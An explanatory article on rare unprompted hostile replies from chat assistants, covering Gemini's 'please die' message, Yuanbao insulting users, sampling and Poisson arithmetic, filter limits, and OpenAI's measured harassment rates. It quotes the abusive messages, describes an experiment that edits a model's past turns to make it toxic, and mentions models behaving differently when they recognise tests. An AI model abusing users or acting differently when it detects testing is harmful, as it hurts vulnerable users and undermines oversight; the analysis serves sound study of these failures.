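# Rare hostile replies from chat assistants used by hundreds of millions of people

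## What is a rare hostile reply, and how does an assistant come to write one?

Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Tencent's Yuanbao are computer programs that answer written messages in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, which learns from a vast amount of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Companies train their assistants to be polite and helpful, and nearly all the replies are both. Occasionally, though, an assistant insults or threatens someone who made an ordinary request. The press has reported cases involving both Gemini and Yuanbao.

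### Gemini, November 2024

Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan, was using Gemini for homework about the difficulties of ageing adults, with his sister Sumedha beside him. Morales reports in *Gemini AI tells the user to die* that about 20 prompts in, Gemini sent a message unrelated to the homework. It opened "This is for you, human. You and only you." In a series of sentences beginning "You are", it called the reader a burden on society and "a stain on the universe", and it ended with "Please die. Please." The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, dates the incident to 13 November 2024. In CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*, Reddy said the message scared him for more than a day.

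Sumedha posted screenshots of the conversation on Reddit along with a Gemini share link, so outsiders could read the whole exchange. VICE read it and found a student trying to get a chatbot to do his homework, with no lead-up to the abuse. Reddy's final message was two pasted true-or-false questions with the answer options still attached. One was about children in households headed by grandparents, and the other was about whether people's social networks expand as they age. Al-Sibai noted in *Google’s Gemini Chatbot Explodes at User, Calling Them “Stain on the Universe”* that earlier questions had dealt with elder abuse.

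Many readers suspected a trick. Some guessed that the user had built a "Gem", a custom persona for Gemini, and designed it to misbehave. Others thought there was a hidden message somewhere. The word "Listen" appears out of place in the middle of Reddy's last paste, and a few people thought he had given spoken instructions that were missing from the log. A simpler explanation is that the test page had a button for reading questions aloud and he copied its label along with everything else. Reddy says he did nothing to incite the reply. Google did not blame him when Al-Sibai asked, but according to Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot tells user to 'please die'*, the company could not rule out a malicious attempt to elicit the message.

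Google gave two slightly different explanations, one about language models in general and one about this particular conversation. It told CBS News that large language models "can sometimes respond with non-sensical responses" and that this was an example. A spokesperson told Information Age, an Australian technology publication, that it was "an isolated incident, specific to this conversation", and that Google was working to stop anyone sharing or continuing the chat. The siblings objected to "non-sensical" because a person alone and in a bad state of mind could have read the message as a push towards suicide. The word also fits poorly because the message is grammatical, addresses its reader directly and keeps to one subject throughout.

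### Yuanbao, January and February 2026

Yuanbao is an assistant that the Chinese social media and gaming company Tencent has built into its messaging app WeChat, and tens of millions of people use it every day. In early January 2026, a user called Jianghan complained on the social network RedNote that Yuanbao had insulted him twice within two hours while he was asking it to debug and change some code. According to The Star's *It's HAL out there*, Yuanbao told him to "get lost", called one request "dumb" and asked whhe couldn't debug the code himself, among other things. He published screenshots and a screen recording. TechNode reported that several users had shared such material, so Jianghan may not have been the only one to receive these replies.

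Tencent apologised in the comments under the post, calling the replies "a low-probability anomaly of the model's output". It said its system logs held no evidence that a human had written them, which mattered because people on Chinese social media had been speculating that an irritated employee was typing. According to *Tencent apologizes for rude AI* (Li, 2026), the company also said its logs showed that the user had done nothing wrong to trigger the response. This clears the user more firmly than Google cleared Reddy, but only Tencent can read its logs, whereas anyone could check the Gemini transcript.

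"Low-probability" is also a little hard to reconcile with "twice within two hours". If every reply carried the same tiny, independent chance of abuse, a single user would hardly ever see two abusive replies so close together. Something the two replies shared, most obviously the conversation itself, may have raised the odds.

The next case came within weeks. On Chinese New Year's Eve a man in Xi'an asked Yuanbao for a festive greeting image and kept asking for changes because he disliked the results. Wallstreetcn's *Yuanbao AI insulted users on New Year's Eve, official apology* (2026) puts the number of requests at about five. The early pictures were harmless, but in the last one an obscenity about the reader's mother replaced the wish for a happy new year and a smooth career. Tencent had described the January replies as a matter of probability. When it apologised again in February, TechNode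 reported, it attributed the fault to abnormal outputs during multi-turn interactions, meaning conversations that run over several exchanges.

### What counts as a hostile reply

A hostile reply is one in which an assistant insults, threatens or demeans the user without being asked to. "Rare" refers to the probability that a single reply, drawn from all of a product's traffic, is hostile. Much of the alarming chatbot text that circulates online falls outside this definition, and a count that included it would mostly measure user behavior.

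Some hostile replies are text the user asked for. A reader commenting on the article by Morales described how to get one: ask a chatbot to fix the typos in a nasty sentence and print only the corrected version, then post a screenshot. Role-play can also produce them, when the user sets up a villain in a story or a persona of the kind people suspected in Reddy's case. In both cases the assistant is following instructions, even if the reply looks ugly once those instructions are cropped out.

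A user can also write abuse into the conversation without asking the model for it. The forum post *LearnLM Becomes Toxic If Its Previous Responses Are Edited to Be Toxic* describes an experiment with one of Google's experimental models in AI Studio, a workbench that lets people rewrite the model's side of a chat. The poster replaced earlier replies with slurs and incitements to suicide. At first the model apologised for the words it now appeared to have written, but after more edits it produced a death wish of its own. The experiment shows how strongly earlier text in a chat can affect the next reply, though the result shouldn't be counted as unprompted hostility.

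Provocation is harder to handle. Someone who swears at an assistant has not exactly requested an insult, but insults usually follow that sort of text, so the definition excludes retaliation. A third of US chatbot users have sworn at or insulted a chatbot, according to survey findings reported by Cawley (2026) in *Don't get irrit-AI-ted*. That figure counts people, not messages, so it includes someone who lost their temper once in two years as well as someone who does so daily. Because so many users do this, anyone looking for hostile replies in real traffic has to read what the user wrote beforehand.

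Strange replies can also come from faults in the serving software, the programs that run a finished model for customers. On 20 February 2024 ChatGPT began sending people gibberish. Popular Science's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* quotes one reply containing the phrase "glad your clickies to grasp-turn-tooth". OpenAI traced the problem to an update that introduced a bug in the step where the model picks the numbers that stand for words. On certain configurations of graphics chips, the code that does the arithmetic returned wrong results, so the model picked slightly wrong numbers and produced word sequences that made no sense.

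The message to Reddy is unlike that specimen. Random errors in arithmetic scramble a text at every step, and they would be very unlikely to produce eight consecutive clauses that all insult the same person in good English. The message's fluency therefore makes a fault of the February 2024 kind a bad explanation. It doesn't rule out a software fault altogether, because a brief one could perhaps change a single word and leave the model to continue coherently from there.

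Some cases are borderline. When Yuanbao called a request "dumb", it demeaned the request, but people may disagree about whether it also demeaned the user. In the New Year case, the insult appeared in an image that the man presumably meant to send to someone else. Both count here because each user got abuse instead of the work he had asked for. A stricter definition would give a lower rate.

### From context to reply

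A language model writes in tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. Before it writes one, it reads the context: the company's standing instructions to the assistant (the system instructions), the earlier turns of the conversation and the user's latest message. From the context it computes a logit, a raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. The software then turns the logits into probabilities with a formula called the softmax. If z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on are the logits, the probability of token i is

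P(i) = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃) + …]

If a model had a vocabulary of only three tokens, with logits of 5, 3 and −4, the exponentials would be about 148.4, 20.1 and 0.018. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 88.1%, 11.9% and 0.011%. The third token has by far the lowest logit, but it would still come up about once in 9,200 draws. An exponential is never zero, so the softmax gives every token in the vocabulary some chance of being picked.

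The software then samples a token at random, based in part on probabilities, as OpenAI noted when it explained the gibberish. Developers can adjust the odds beforehand by dividing the logits by a number called the sampling temperature or by discarding the least likely tokens, but ordinary chat products usually keep some randomness, so two people who send identical messages can get different answers. The software adds the chosen token to the context, the model computes new logits from the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the software samples a token that marks the end of the reply.

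The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated given all the tokens before it. If every token in a friendly 100-token answer had a probability of 0.8, the chance of that exact answer would be 0.8^100, or about one in five billion. Any particular long reply is very improbable, even a friendly one, so it means little that the exact message Reddy received had a tiny probability. The relevant figure is the total probability of all the replies that would count as hostile in that context, whatever their wording.

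That total depends heavily on a few early tokens. The message to Reddy began with "This is", a normal way to start answering a true-or-false question, and the next words should have been something like "true" or "false". Once the model wrote "for you, human" instead, it was continuing a passage that read like the start of a threat, and each hostile sentence made another more likely. The five consecutive sentences that begin "You are a" look like an example of this, though that is a guess from the shape of the text, and only the logits could settle it. On this account, the model needs to draw something very unlikely only once or twice, rather than at every word of the paragraph. Hostile text doesn't always lead straight to more. In the LearnLM experiment, the model apologised for abuse already in its context before it finally joined in.

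Chat products add checks around the model. Google says Gemini has safety filters against disrespectful and violent content, as CBS News noted, but the message to Reddy got past them. The probability that a product's reply is hostile therefore depends on how often the model drafts something hostile and how often the filters miss it.

The probabilities come from two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of documents such as books, news articles, code and forum conversations. In post-training, developers give it dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust it so that helpful, accurate replies become more likely and harmful ones less likely.

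After only the first stage of training, the model is a poor assistant. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* gives the example of a model that responds to a question about the capital of France with more quiz questions, because quiz questions tend to follow one another in the training text. If the question is labeled as the user's and followed by a blank assistant turn, the model answers it. Post-training keeps this chat format. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe an assistant's response as a sampled completion of the assistant's turn in a dialogue, and compare the model to an author who has to work out what each character would say. The training documents also contain a lot of rude language. An industry analyst quoted by Li speculated that Yuanbao had picked up its offensive language from programmers' notes.

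### "Bad luck" and "something hidden came out"

People who hear about a case like Reddy's tend to explain it in one of two ways. Both explanations appeared within days in the comments on *The Machine Snaps* (2024), a post on the community site MetaFilter. Some commenters thought the message was to be expected from a language model that regurgitates its training text, and others believed that the AI "had just had enough".

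The first explanation is bad luck. A reply is a random draw, and this person happened to get a bad one. Tencent's phrase about a low-probability anomaly and Google's remark about what large language models sometimes do both fit this explanation. Niusha Shafiabady, who works on computational intelligence at the Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that from an algorithmic point of view there was "nothing really special about" the reply. Shafiabady described such software as a black box, said nobody can predict how it will react to every possible situation, and suggested that Gemini had produced text on the conversation's negative theme instead of answering the question. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, said in the same article that machines have become very good at the formulas of human communication without deeply understanding what they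 produce.

The other reading is that a hostile reply reveals something the assistant's politeness usually hides. In the Google developer forum thread *Regarding viral post where gemini tells user to "please die"*, one contributor wrote that Gemini had told the user "exactly how it feels", and thought the response appropriate because the user was cheating on a test about elder abuse. Another replied that AI feels no anger and only predicts text.

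People in AI draw this idea as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction, wearing a smiley-face mask. O'Toole (2024), in *Meme in AI*, brought the Gemini message into a discussion of the drawing on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, commenting that the message would suit a horror screenplay and was almost too on-the-nose. According to Marks and colleagues, accepting the shoggoth picture means believing that the model has some agency of its own beyond producing plausible text, and that it plays the assistant for inscrutable reasons. They contrast this with a view of the model as something like an operating system, which runs a simulation with the assistant as a character inside it and has no goals of its own that it could use the character to pursue.

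## How does a tiny probability turn into regular incidents?

How often a chat assistant insults users depends on both the probability that any one reply is hostile and the number of replies it writes. Tencent called Yuanbao's insults a low-probability anomaly. Even if that is correct, a risk too small for any one person to worry about can still produce incidents every week when the product writes billions of replies a day.

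### How many replies there are

Companies publish user numbers more readily than message numbers. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), dated 29 September, claimed a "collective" 1.2 billion weekly users. On 2 November Adam Fry, who runs consumer products at OpenAI, gave the same figure for ChatGPT and said it had been 1 billion 60 days earlier, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a Chinese news report. The two statements don't quite fit, because steady growth from 1 billion in early September would have brought ChatGPT to just under 1.1 billion by the end of that month. Perhaps the September figure included other products, as OpenAI's July figure of 1 billion did. CTV News reported that the July figure covered all the company's AI interfaces, including its programming tool Codex. Either way, ChatGPT has grown fast from about 400 million weekly users in February 2025, according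 to TNW's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026).

Google announced on 11 August 2026 that its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million the previous October. SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) notes that Google has not explained how it defines a monthly active user, and that many people got Gemini by default because it is built into Android and Chrome. A billion monthly users is also a weaker claim than a billion weekly users. OpenAI counts only people who sent a message in the past seven days as active, according to the notes to its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).

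The last firm count of messages is from mid-2025. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), as quoted in National Review, reports that 700 million users were sending 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. That is 2.57 billion messages a day, or about 26 a week for each user. UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* converts the rounded figure of 2.5 billion a day to roughly 29,000 messages a second.

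OpenAI's more recent usage reports, including *From asking to doing* (2026), break messages down by topic, country and age but don't give a total, so any figure for late 2026 is a guess. If 1.2 billion weekly users each send 26 messages a week, the total is about 4.4 billion a day. It could be higher, because OpenAI found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. It could also be lower if the newest users send fewer messages, or if some of the 1.2 billion mostly use other products.

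Fry's interview allows a rough check. He said ChatGPT handles about a fifth as many search-type queries as Google, counting only questions that make ChatGPT look something up on the web. Google said in March 2025 that it handled about 14 billion searches a day. A fifth of that is 2.8 billion, which doesn't include plain writing and coding requests.

So 2.5 billion messages a day is probably too low by now. The calculations below still use it because it is close to the last published count. Using 4.4 billion instead would multiply the daily totals by about 1.8. The calculations also assume one reply per message, which is only roughly true because users can regenerate a reply without sending a new message.

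### The expected count

If each reply has a probability p of being hostile, N replies will contain pN hostile ones on average. With p at one in a billion and N at 2.5 billion, that average is 2.5.

The reasoning takes two steps. Give every reply a score of 1 if it is hostile and 0 if it isn't. The average score of reply number i is then just its probability of being hostile, pᵢ. The number of hostile replies is the sum of all the scores, and the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages:

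expected count = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N = pN

where p is the mean of all the individual probabilities. Nothing in this argument requires the replies to be equally risky. Some contexts may be thousands of times more dangerous than others, and the expected count will still be the mean probability times the number of replies. Nor do the replies have to be independent of one another.

### The chance of at least one

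The probability that at least one hostile reply occurs is a different quantity, and it does need independence. If each reply is harmless with probability 1 − p, and the replies don't influence each other, then all N are harmless with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one hostile reply is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

For very small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p, so (1 − p)^N is almost exactly exp(−pN). That gives a handier version:

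1 − exp(−pN)

The number of hostile replies in a day follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of rare independent events. If each of N replies has probability p of being hostile, and λ = pN, the probability of exactly k hostile replies is exp(−λ) × λᵏ / k!. At one in a billion and 2.5 billion replies a day, λ is 2.5. The probability of no hostile replies that day is then exp(−2.5), or 0.082, so the chance of at least one is about 92%. The distribution still holds if the risk varies from reply to reply, as long as each risk is small.

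People easily confuse the expected count with the chance of at least one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, a paper mostly about how often models comply with harmful requests, not about hostile replies, make the slip in a footnote. They imagine a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, and conclude that the model would on average produce "at least one harmful output each day". In support they write that 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ is approximately nε, which equals 1. (Their ε and n are p and N here.)

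The average is one harmful output a day, but the expression on the left equals 0.632, so a given day has a 63% chance of at least one and a 37% chance of none. Another 37% of days would bring exactly one, 18% would bring two, and 8% three or more. The shortcut only works when pN is well below 1. At pN = 0.1 it gives 10%, which is close enough to the correct 9.5% for most purposes, but at pN = 2.5 it would give a probability of 250%. The paper's method doesn't depend on the footnote, because the method estimates the probability of harm for one query at a time.

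The distinction also matters less over longer periods. If one event is expected per day, the chance of a week without any is exp(−7), or about one in 1,100.

### What different values of p would mean

| Per-reply probability (p) | Expected per day | Expected per year | Chance of at least one on a given day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2,500 | 912,500 | over 99.999% |
| 1 in 100 million | 25 | 9,125 | over 99.999% |
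| 1 in a billion | 2.5 | about 910 | 92% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.25 | about 91 | 22% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.025 | about 9 | 2.5% |
| 1.1 in a trillion | 0.0027 | 1 | 0.27% |

All of these figures assume 2.5 billion independent replies a day. The section on measured rates takes up which rows are realistic.

For hostile replies to average one a year, as in the last row, p has to be extremely small. A product that writes 2.5 billion replies a day writes about 912 billion a year, so p has to be near 1.1 in a trillion. Even then, the 63% chance of at least one hostile reply applies to each year instead of each day, so about one year in three would pass without one. For a 95% chance of a year with no hostile replies, p would need to be around one in 18 trillion.

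The counts are also steadier than most people would expect of accidents. The standard deviation of a Poisson count, or its typical spread, is the square root of its average. At one in a million, the average is 2,500 hostile replies a day and the standard deviation is 50, so nearly every day would bring between 2,400 and 2,600. At one in a billion, the daily count would usually vary between zero and six, but the yearly total would nearly always be between 850 and 970. This is why Tencent could truthfully call a reply a low-probability anomaly and still have to apologise again a few weeks later. The company can't predict which user will get the next one, but it could forecast the yearly total quite well if it knew p.

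Traffic growth alone increases the number of hostile replies. If daily replies have gone from 2.5 billion to 4.4 billion since mid-2025, the number of hostile replies from an unchanged model would have risen by about 76%. The developer would have to cut p by roughly 43% to keep the number level. So a growing number of incidents is weak evidence that assistants are becoming more hostile.

### The risk to one person

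An individual user receives relatively few replies. Someone who sends ten messages a day gets 3,650 replies a year. If one reply in a billion is hostile, the chance of getting at least one that year is about one in 274,000. The average user in July 2025 sent fewer than four messages a day, which lowers the yearly risk to about one in 750,000. Someone who sends 200 messages a day would face a yearly risk of about one in 13,700.

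The same p therefore means that a typical person could use the assistant for many lifetimes without being insulted, even though it insults somebody nearly every day. The individual figure is more useful to a user deciding whether to trust the product with homework, while the aggregate figure matters more to a company deciding whether to staff a response team, or to anyone worried about the vulnerable people among a billion users.

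At a higher p, the individual risk is no longer negligible. If p is one in a million, someone who gets ten replies a day has about a one in 274 chance of getting a hostile one each year. In a company with a thousand such users, three or four would get one each year.

Odds of hundreds of thousands to one against Vidhay Reddy getting a hostile message from Gemini don't show that he tricked it into sending one. Among hundreds of millions of users, someone was always likely to get such a message, and hardly anyone would have heard of Reddy if it had gone to someone else. Likewise, the odds against a particular lottery winner don't show that she cheated. To judge whether a screenshot is genuine, a reader would have to compare how often real hostile replies reach the public with how often people fake or provoke them.

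### Per reply, per conversation, per user

Published rates use different units, which can make the same events look common or rare. Suppose a product writes a billion replies in some period, across 200 million conversations with 40 million users. If 1,000 of those replies are hostile, p is one in a million.

If every hostile reply falls in a different conversation with a different user, one conversation in 200,000 contains a hostile reply and one user in 40,000 sees one. If hostile replies instead come in runs of four, because an assistant that has started insulting someone tends to continue, they affect only 250 conversations and 250 users, or one conversation in 800,000 and one user in 160,000. The probability per reply is one in a million in both cases.

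Jianghan, the Yuanbao user who was insulted twice within two hours, would add two to a count of hostile replies and one to a count of affected users. An engineer comparing two versions of a model may reasonably care most about the number of replies. The number of people affected seems more relevant to harm, though getting four death wishes is presumably worse than getting one.

The risk also grows with conversation length. If replies are independent, the chance that a conversation of m replies contains a hostile one is about m × p, so a 20-reply homework session like Reddy's carries about 20 times the risk of a single question. A product whose users hold long conversations will therefore have a higher rate of hostile replies per conversation than one whose users ask quick questions, even if p is the same for both. The rate per conversation also depends on users' habits, since some people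 start a new chat for every question and others keep one going for months.

Agents complicate the count further. A coding agent may write dozens of intermediate messages before it reports back on a single instruction. Including those messages in N gives a lower rate than counting only the text that the user reads.

### When replies are not independent

The formula for the chance of at least one hostile reply assumes that one such reply doesn't make another more or less likely. In real products, this assumption can fail in several ways, nearly all of which make incidents cluster.

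A faulty update is the simplest way for incidents to cluster. In February 2024, an update made ChatGPT produce gibberish. Suppose a similar fault raised an assistant's chance of giving a hostile reply from one in ten billion to one in a million for one hour each year. At 104 million replies an hour, the assistant would normally give about 91 hostile replies a year. The bad hour would add about 104, more than half the year's total.

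Averaged over the year, p in this example is about 2.1 in ten billion. Nearly four days in five would have no incidents, and one day would have a hundred-odd. If incidents were independent and p stayed at its average, about two days in five would have at least one. The expected yearly count is 195 either way, because expected counts don't depend on independence.

For any given yearly total, bunching means more quiet days and worse bad ones. If the daily expected count λ varies, the chance of a day with no incidents is the average of exp(−λ). By Jensen's inequality, this is at least as large as exp(−λ) calculated from the average λ. A company with full logs can check for bunching by comparing the variance of its daily counts with their average. The two should be about equal for independent events, but in the example above the variance would be more than 50 times the average.

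A shared trigger can have the same effect without any fault in the software. Many people send an assistant nearly the same thing at the same time, as when students paste questions from one online test or people ask for a greeting picture on Chinese New Year's Eve. If one such request had a one-in-a-thousand chance of drawing a hostile reply, and a million people sent it that evening, about a thousand of them would get one. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewordings can change the probability of a harmful answer by orders of magnitude. They tested only harmful requests, but their finding makes it plausible that ordinary wording could also be a trigger.

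Replies within a single conversation also depend on one another, and Jianghan's two insults allow a test of how much this matters. Suppose he received 100 replies in those two hours, a generous estimate, and each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of being hostile. The chance of at least one hostile reply in the session is then about one in 10,000, and the chance of two or more is about one in 200 million. So for every user who got two or more, about 20,000 should have got just one. If p were one in a billion, the ratio would be about 20 million to one. TechNode reported that several users had shared such material, far fewer than 20,000. Most people who get a rude reply surely never post it, so this comparison is uncertain, but a shared cause still seems more likely than two independent failures.

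### What a filter can and cannot do

If d is the probability that the model drafts a hostile reply and m is the share of hostile drafts that the product's filter misses, then the probability that a user receives one is

p = d × m

If one draft in a billion is hostile, a filter that misses 10% of hostile drafts would let through one hostile reply in ten billion, cutting the expected count from 2.5 a day to about 91 a year. To reach one a year by filtering alone, the company would need a filter that misses only about 0.11% of hostile drafts.

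Adding a second filter helps less than multiplying the two miss rates would suggest. Two filters that each miss 10% of hostile drafts would together miss 1% if their mistakes were independent. But filters trained on similar examples tend to miss the same drafts, such as a cold, well-written insult with no rude words. In the worst case, the second filter catches nothing that the first one missed.

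The harder problem is false alarms. Assume, purely for illustration, that a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless replies, which would be a good score on most classification tasks. At 2.5 billion replies a day it would flag 2.5 million harmless ones. If the model drafts hostile replies at a rate of one in a billion, the filter would catch at most 2.5 real ones among them. The share of flagged replies that really are hostile is

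d(1 − m) / [d(1 − m) + f(1 − d)]

where f is the false-alarm rate. Here that comes to about one in a million. For half the flags to be right, f would have to be about as small as d itself, meaning roughly one false alarm per billion harmless replies.

The effect of 2.5 million false alarms a day depends on what the company does with them. If people had to read each one, at 30 seconds apiece, it would take about 2,600 full-time reviewers. If the product replaced each flagged reply with an apology, someone who sends ten messages a day would lose three or four good answers a year to avoid a hostile reply they would otherwise see about once in 274,000 years. Few users would agree to this if someone explained it to them.

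Another option is to discard the flagged draft and have the model write a new one. This takes about 0.1% more computing, and most users would notice nothing except perhaps a short delay. It works less well in the contexts where it is most needed. If half of all drafts in a context are hostile, the replacement is as likely to be hostile as the original. With a filter that misses 10% of hostile drafts, the user would end up with a hostile reply about 9% of the time, compared with 5% if the conversation stopped at the flagged draft. Many assistants also show a reply as they write it, so a filter that waits for the finished text may act only after the user has read the opening lines.

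Another common design uses a fast filter on everything and a slower, more careful one on whatever the first flags. If the second filter also had a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and its mistakes were independent of the first's, the 2.5 million flags a day would shrink to 2,500. A small team could read those, but at most one in every thousand would be a real case.

The two filters' errors are probably not independent either. A filter that checks only the reply can't distinguish unprompted abuse from abuse that the user asked for, such as a villain's speech or a nasty letter with its typos corrected, so both filters would flag the same speech. Checking the context as well would work better but takes more computing. A text filter wouldn't have caught the obscenity that Yuanbao put in a New Year picture, unless the product also read the words in its images. That gap is growing. According to IT之家,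 ChatGPT users now generate 1.5 billion images a week. If one image in a billion carried an insult, that would be about 78 a year.

Filters are better at spotting bad releases than at judging single replies. In the example of the faulty hour, the model wrote about 104 extra hostile replies. The first filter raises about 104,000 false alarms in a normal hour, with a standard deviation of about 320, so 104 more would be too few to notice. After the second filter, a normal hour brings only about 104 flags, with a standard deviation of about 10. An extra hundred would roughly double the count, and an engineer watching the total would see the jump at once. Real traffic also varies with the time of day, since people ask for more villains' speeches in the evening than in the morning, and the alarm threshold would have to allow for that.

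## How often do deployed assistants write hostile text?

Choosing between the rows of the previous section's table requires measuring how often assistants write hostile replies. The closest published measurement is from OpenAI, whose researchers sampled real ChatGPT conversations and counted the replies that broke the company's rules on harassment and hate. Both categories also include abuse that the user asked for and abuse of people outside the conversation, so the counts give only a rough and very loose upper limit on how common hostile replies are.

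### How OpenAI counted

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. Companies usually test models on prompts written or chosen for their difficulty. Those tests show how a model handles difficult prompts but give little idea of how often it misbehaves in ordinary use.

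The OpenAI team instead picks user messages at random from recent traffic with the current model. It cuts each conversation off after that message and has the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated grader, the language model GPT-5 Thinking, marks whether the reply fits a written description of one kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that fit is the forecast. After the release, the team runs the same grader on the new model's replies to real users and checks how far off the forecast was.

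The study covers 20 kinds of misbehaviour and about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 are with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each are with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four are "Thinking" models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they reply. The grader labelled only the last reply in each conversation.

The team publicly registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered its final forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

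Using real conversations also makes it less likely that a model will recognise a test. Models often can, and one that behaves better when it does would look less hostile than it is. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's summary of the study, reports that when GPT-5.2 was asked to sort conversations into tests and ordinary use, it labelled at least 98.9% of every group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

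### Harassment and hate in ChatGPT traffic

The table gives the forecast and the production rate for both categories, per 100,000 assistant turns.

| Model | Conversations sampled | Harassment, forecast | Harassment, production | Hate, forecast | Hate, production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | about 200,000 | none | 32.0 | none | 11.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | about 200,000 | 38.6 | 70.4 | 20.2 | 38.0 |
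| GPT-5.2 | about 200,000 | 29.2 | 56.0 | 27.6 | 17.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | about 700,000 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 25.1 | 39.0 |

For GPT-5.4, the grader marked about one reply in 1,600 as harassment and one in 2,600 as hate. GPT-5's harassment rate is based on only about 64 marked replies, so chance alone could have put it anywhere from roughly 25 to 41 per 100,000 replies. GPT-5.4's is based on about 440, which narrows the range to about 58 to 70. The difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 could be chance, but the doubling from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 is too large for that.

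It's harder to say how much of that doubling was due to the model. The simulated rate of harassment also rose, from 27.5 for GPT-5 to 38.6 for GPT-5.1, so the new model probably wrote more of it. But the rate in production rose more, and what people ask for also changes. Williams and colleagues found that for a typical category, the rate varied more between weeks under one model than between one model and the next. They caution that OpenAI also changed its system instructions during those weeks, which could account for some of the variation.

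### What the grader was looking for

The study defines harassment as "abusive, hostile, or threatening content directed at a person or group", excluding anything that counts as hate. It defines hate as "abusive, demeaning, or violent content targeting protected classes". Neither definition mentions who asked for the text or whether it targeted the user.

A vicious letter to a landlord, written on request, could therefore count as harassment, as could a cruel speech for the bully in a user's novel or a joke that mocked a colleague too harshly. The message Vidhay Reddy got from Gemini would also count, but the published rate wouldn't distinguish it from the letter to the landlord because unprompted abuse of the user isn't one of the 20 categories.

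Such abuse must be a small part of the total. The average ChatGPT user sent about 26 messages a week in mid-2025, or about 1,350 a year. If 63.4 replies in every 100,000 were hostile, that person would get one about every 14 months. Hundreds of millions of people would have had an experience like Reddy's, and his would not have been news. It is very unlikely that so many would have kept quiet.

The per-reply probability p is then the harassment rate multiplied by the share of harassing replies that are unprompted and aimed at the user. Nobody has published that share. For GPT-5.4, p would be about one in 158,000 if the share were one in 100, and about one in 16 million if it were one in 10,000. OpenAI could narrow this range by having someone read the 440 or so marked replies and the conversations that led to them, which would take one person a few days.

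The ceiling is rough. Abuse of a user for their religion or race would fall under hate, so a more careful ceiling would add the hate and harassment rates, giving about 102 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4. That sum counts some replies twice because the categories overlap. The grader also misses some abuse, and a reply can be hostile without breaking a harassment policy. Yuanbao was rude when it told a programmer to "get lost", but a grader checking for abuse and threats might well not have flagged it.

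### Why the rate doesn't apply to all traffic

The sample differs from ChatGPT's traffic as a whole, so its rate of 63.4 harassing replies per 100,000 does not apply to all 2.5 billion daily replies. Multiplying the two gives about 1.6 million a day, which would be wrong even as an estimate of harassment.

The clearest difference from ordinary ChatGPT use is that the figures cover only Thinking models. Most ChatGPT traffic goes through faster modes that do little or no reasoning before answering. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on the August update to that model, explains that the company ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings to capture performance for the "vast majority of usage". A model that reasons first might be less likely to insult someone unprompted, or it might just be better at writing the insults people ask for. The Thinking figures don't show which.

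The sample also leaves out many users. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats, which people may choose for sensitive subjects, and conversations with file attachments. They also excluded ChatGPT Enterprise customers, users of the coding tool Codex, and anyone using the models through the API that other companies build products on. The sample could therefore include someone who pastes code into ChatGPT for debugging, as Jianghan did with Yuanbao, but not someone who does the same work in Codex.

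Then there are the grader's mistakes. With m as the share of harassing replies that the grader misses and f as the share of harmless replies it wrongly marks, the measured rate is

measured rate = r(1 − m) + f(1 − r)

where r is the true rate of harassment. If f were only 0.05%, which would be an excellent score, false alarms alone would add 50 per 100,000 to the measured rate. Most of the 63.4 could then be error. The researchers used graders that OpenAI had already validated, but they still describe the rates as outputs of a measurement procedure that may be imperfect.

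OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, gives an example of such a mistake. GPT-5.5 scored worse than GPT-5.4 on a set of difficult prompts about hate, and OpenAI traced the poor score to requests to translate text with disallowed content. Its policies allow such translations, so the test counted acceptable replies as failures. The test used selected prompts, but people often ask ChatGPT for translations, and the same mistake could inflate a rate measured in production.

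### Rates in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI first published figures like these in March 2026, in the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, as the share of replies that did not break a rule. For harassment, this was 99.9441% for GPT-5.2 and a forecast of 99.9534% for GPT-5.4, or about 56 and 47 violations per 100,000 replies. OpenAI expected the real violation rate to be lower than its forecast because the forecast covered the model alone, and ChatGPT has further safeguards. The researchers later measured a rate of 63.4 per 100,000 in production.

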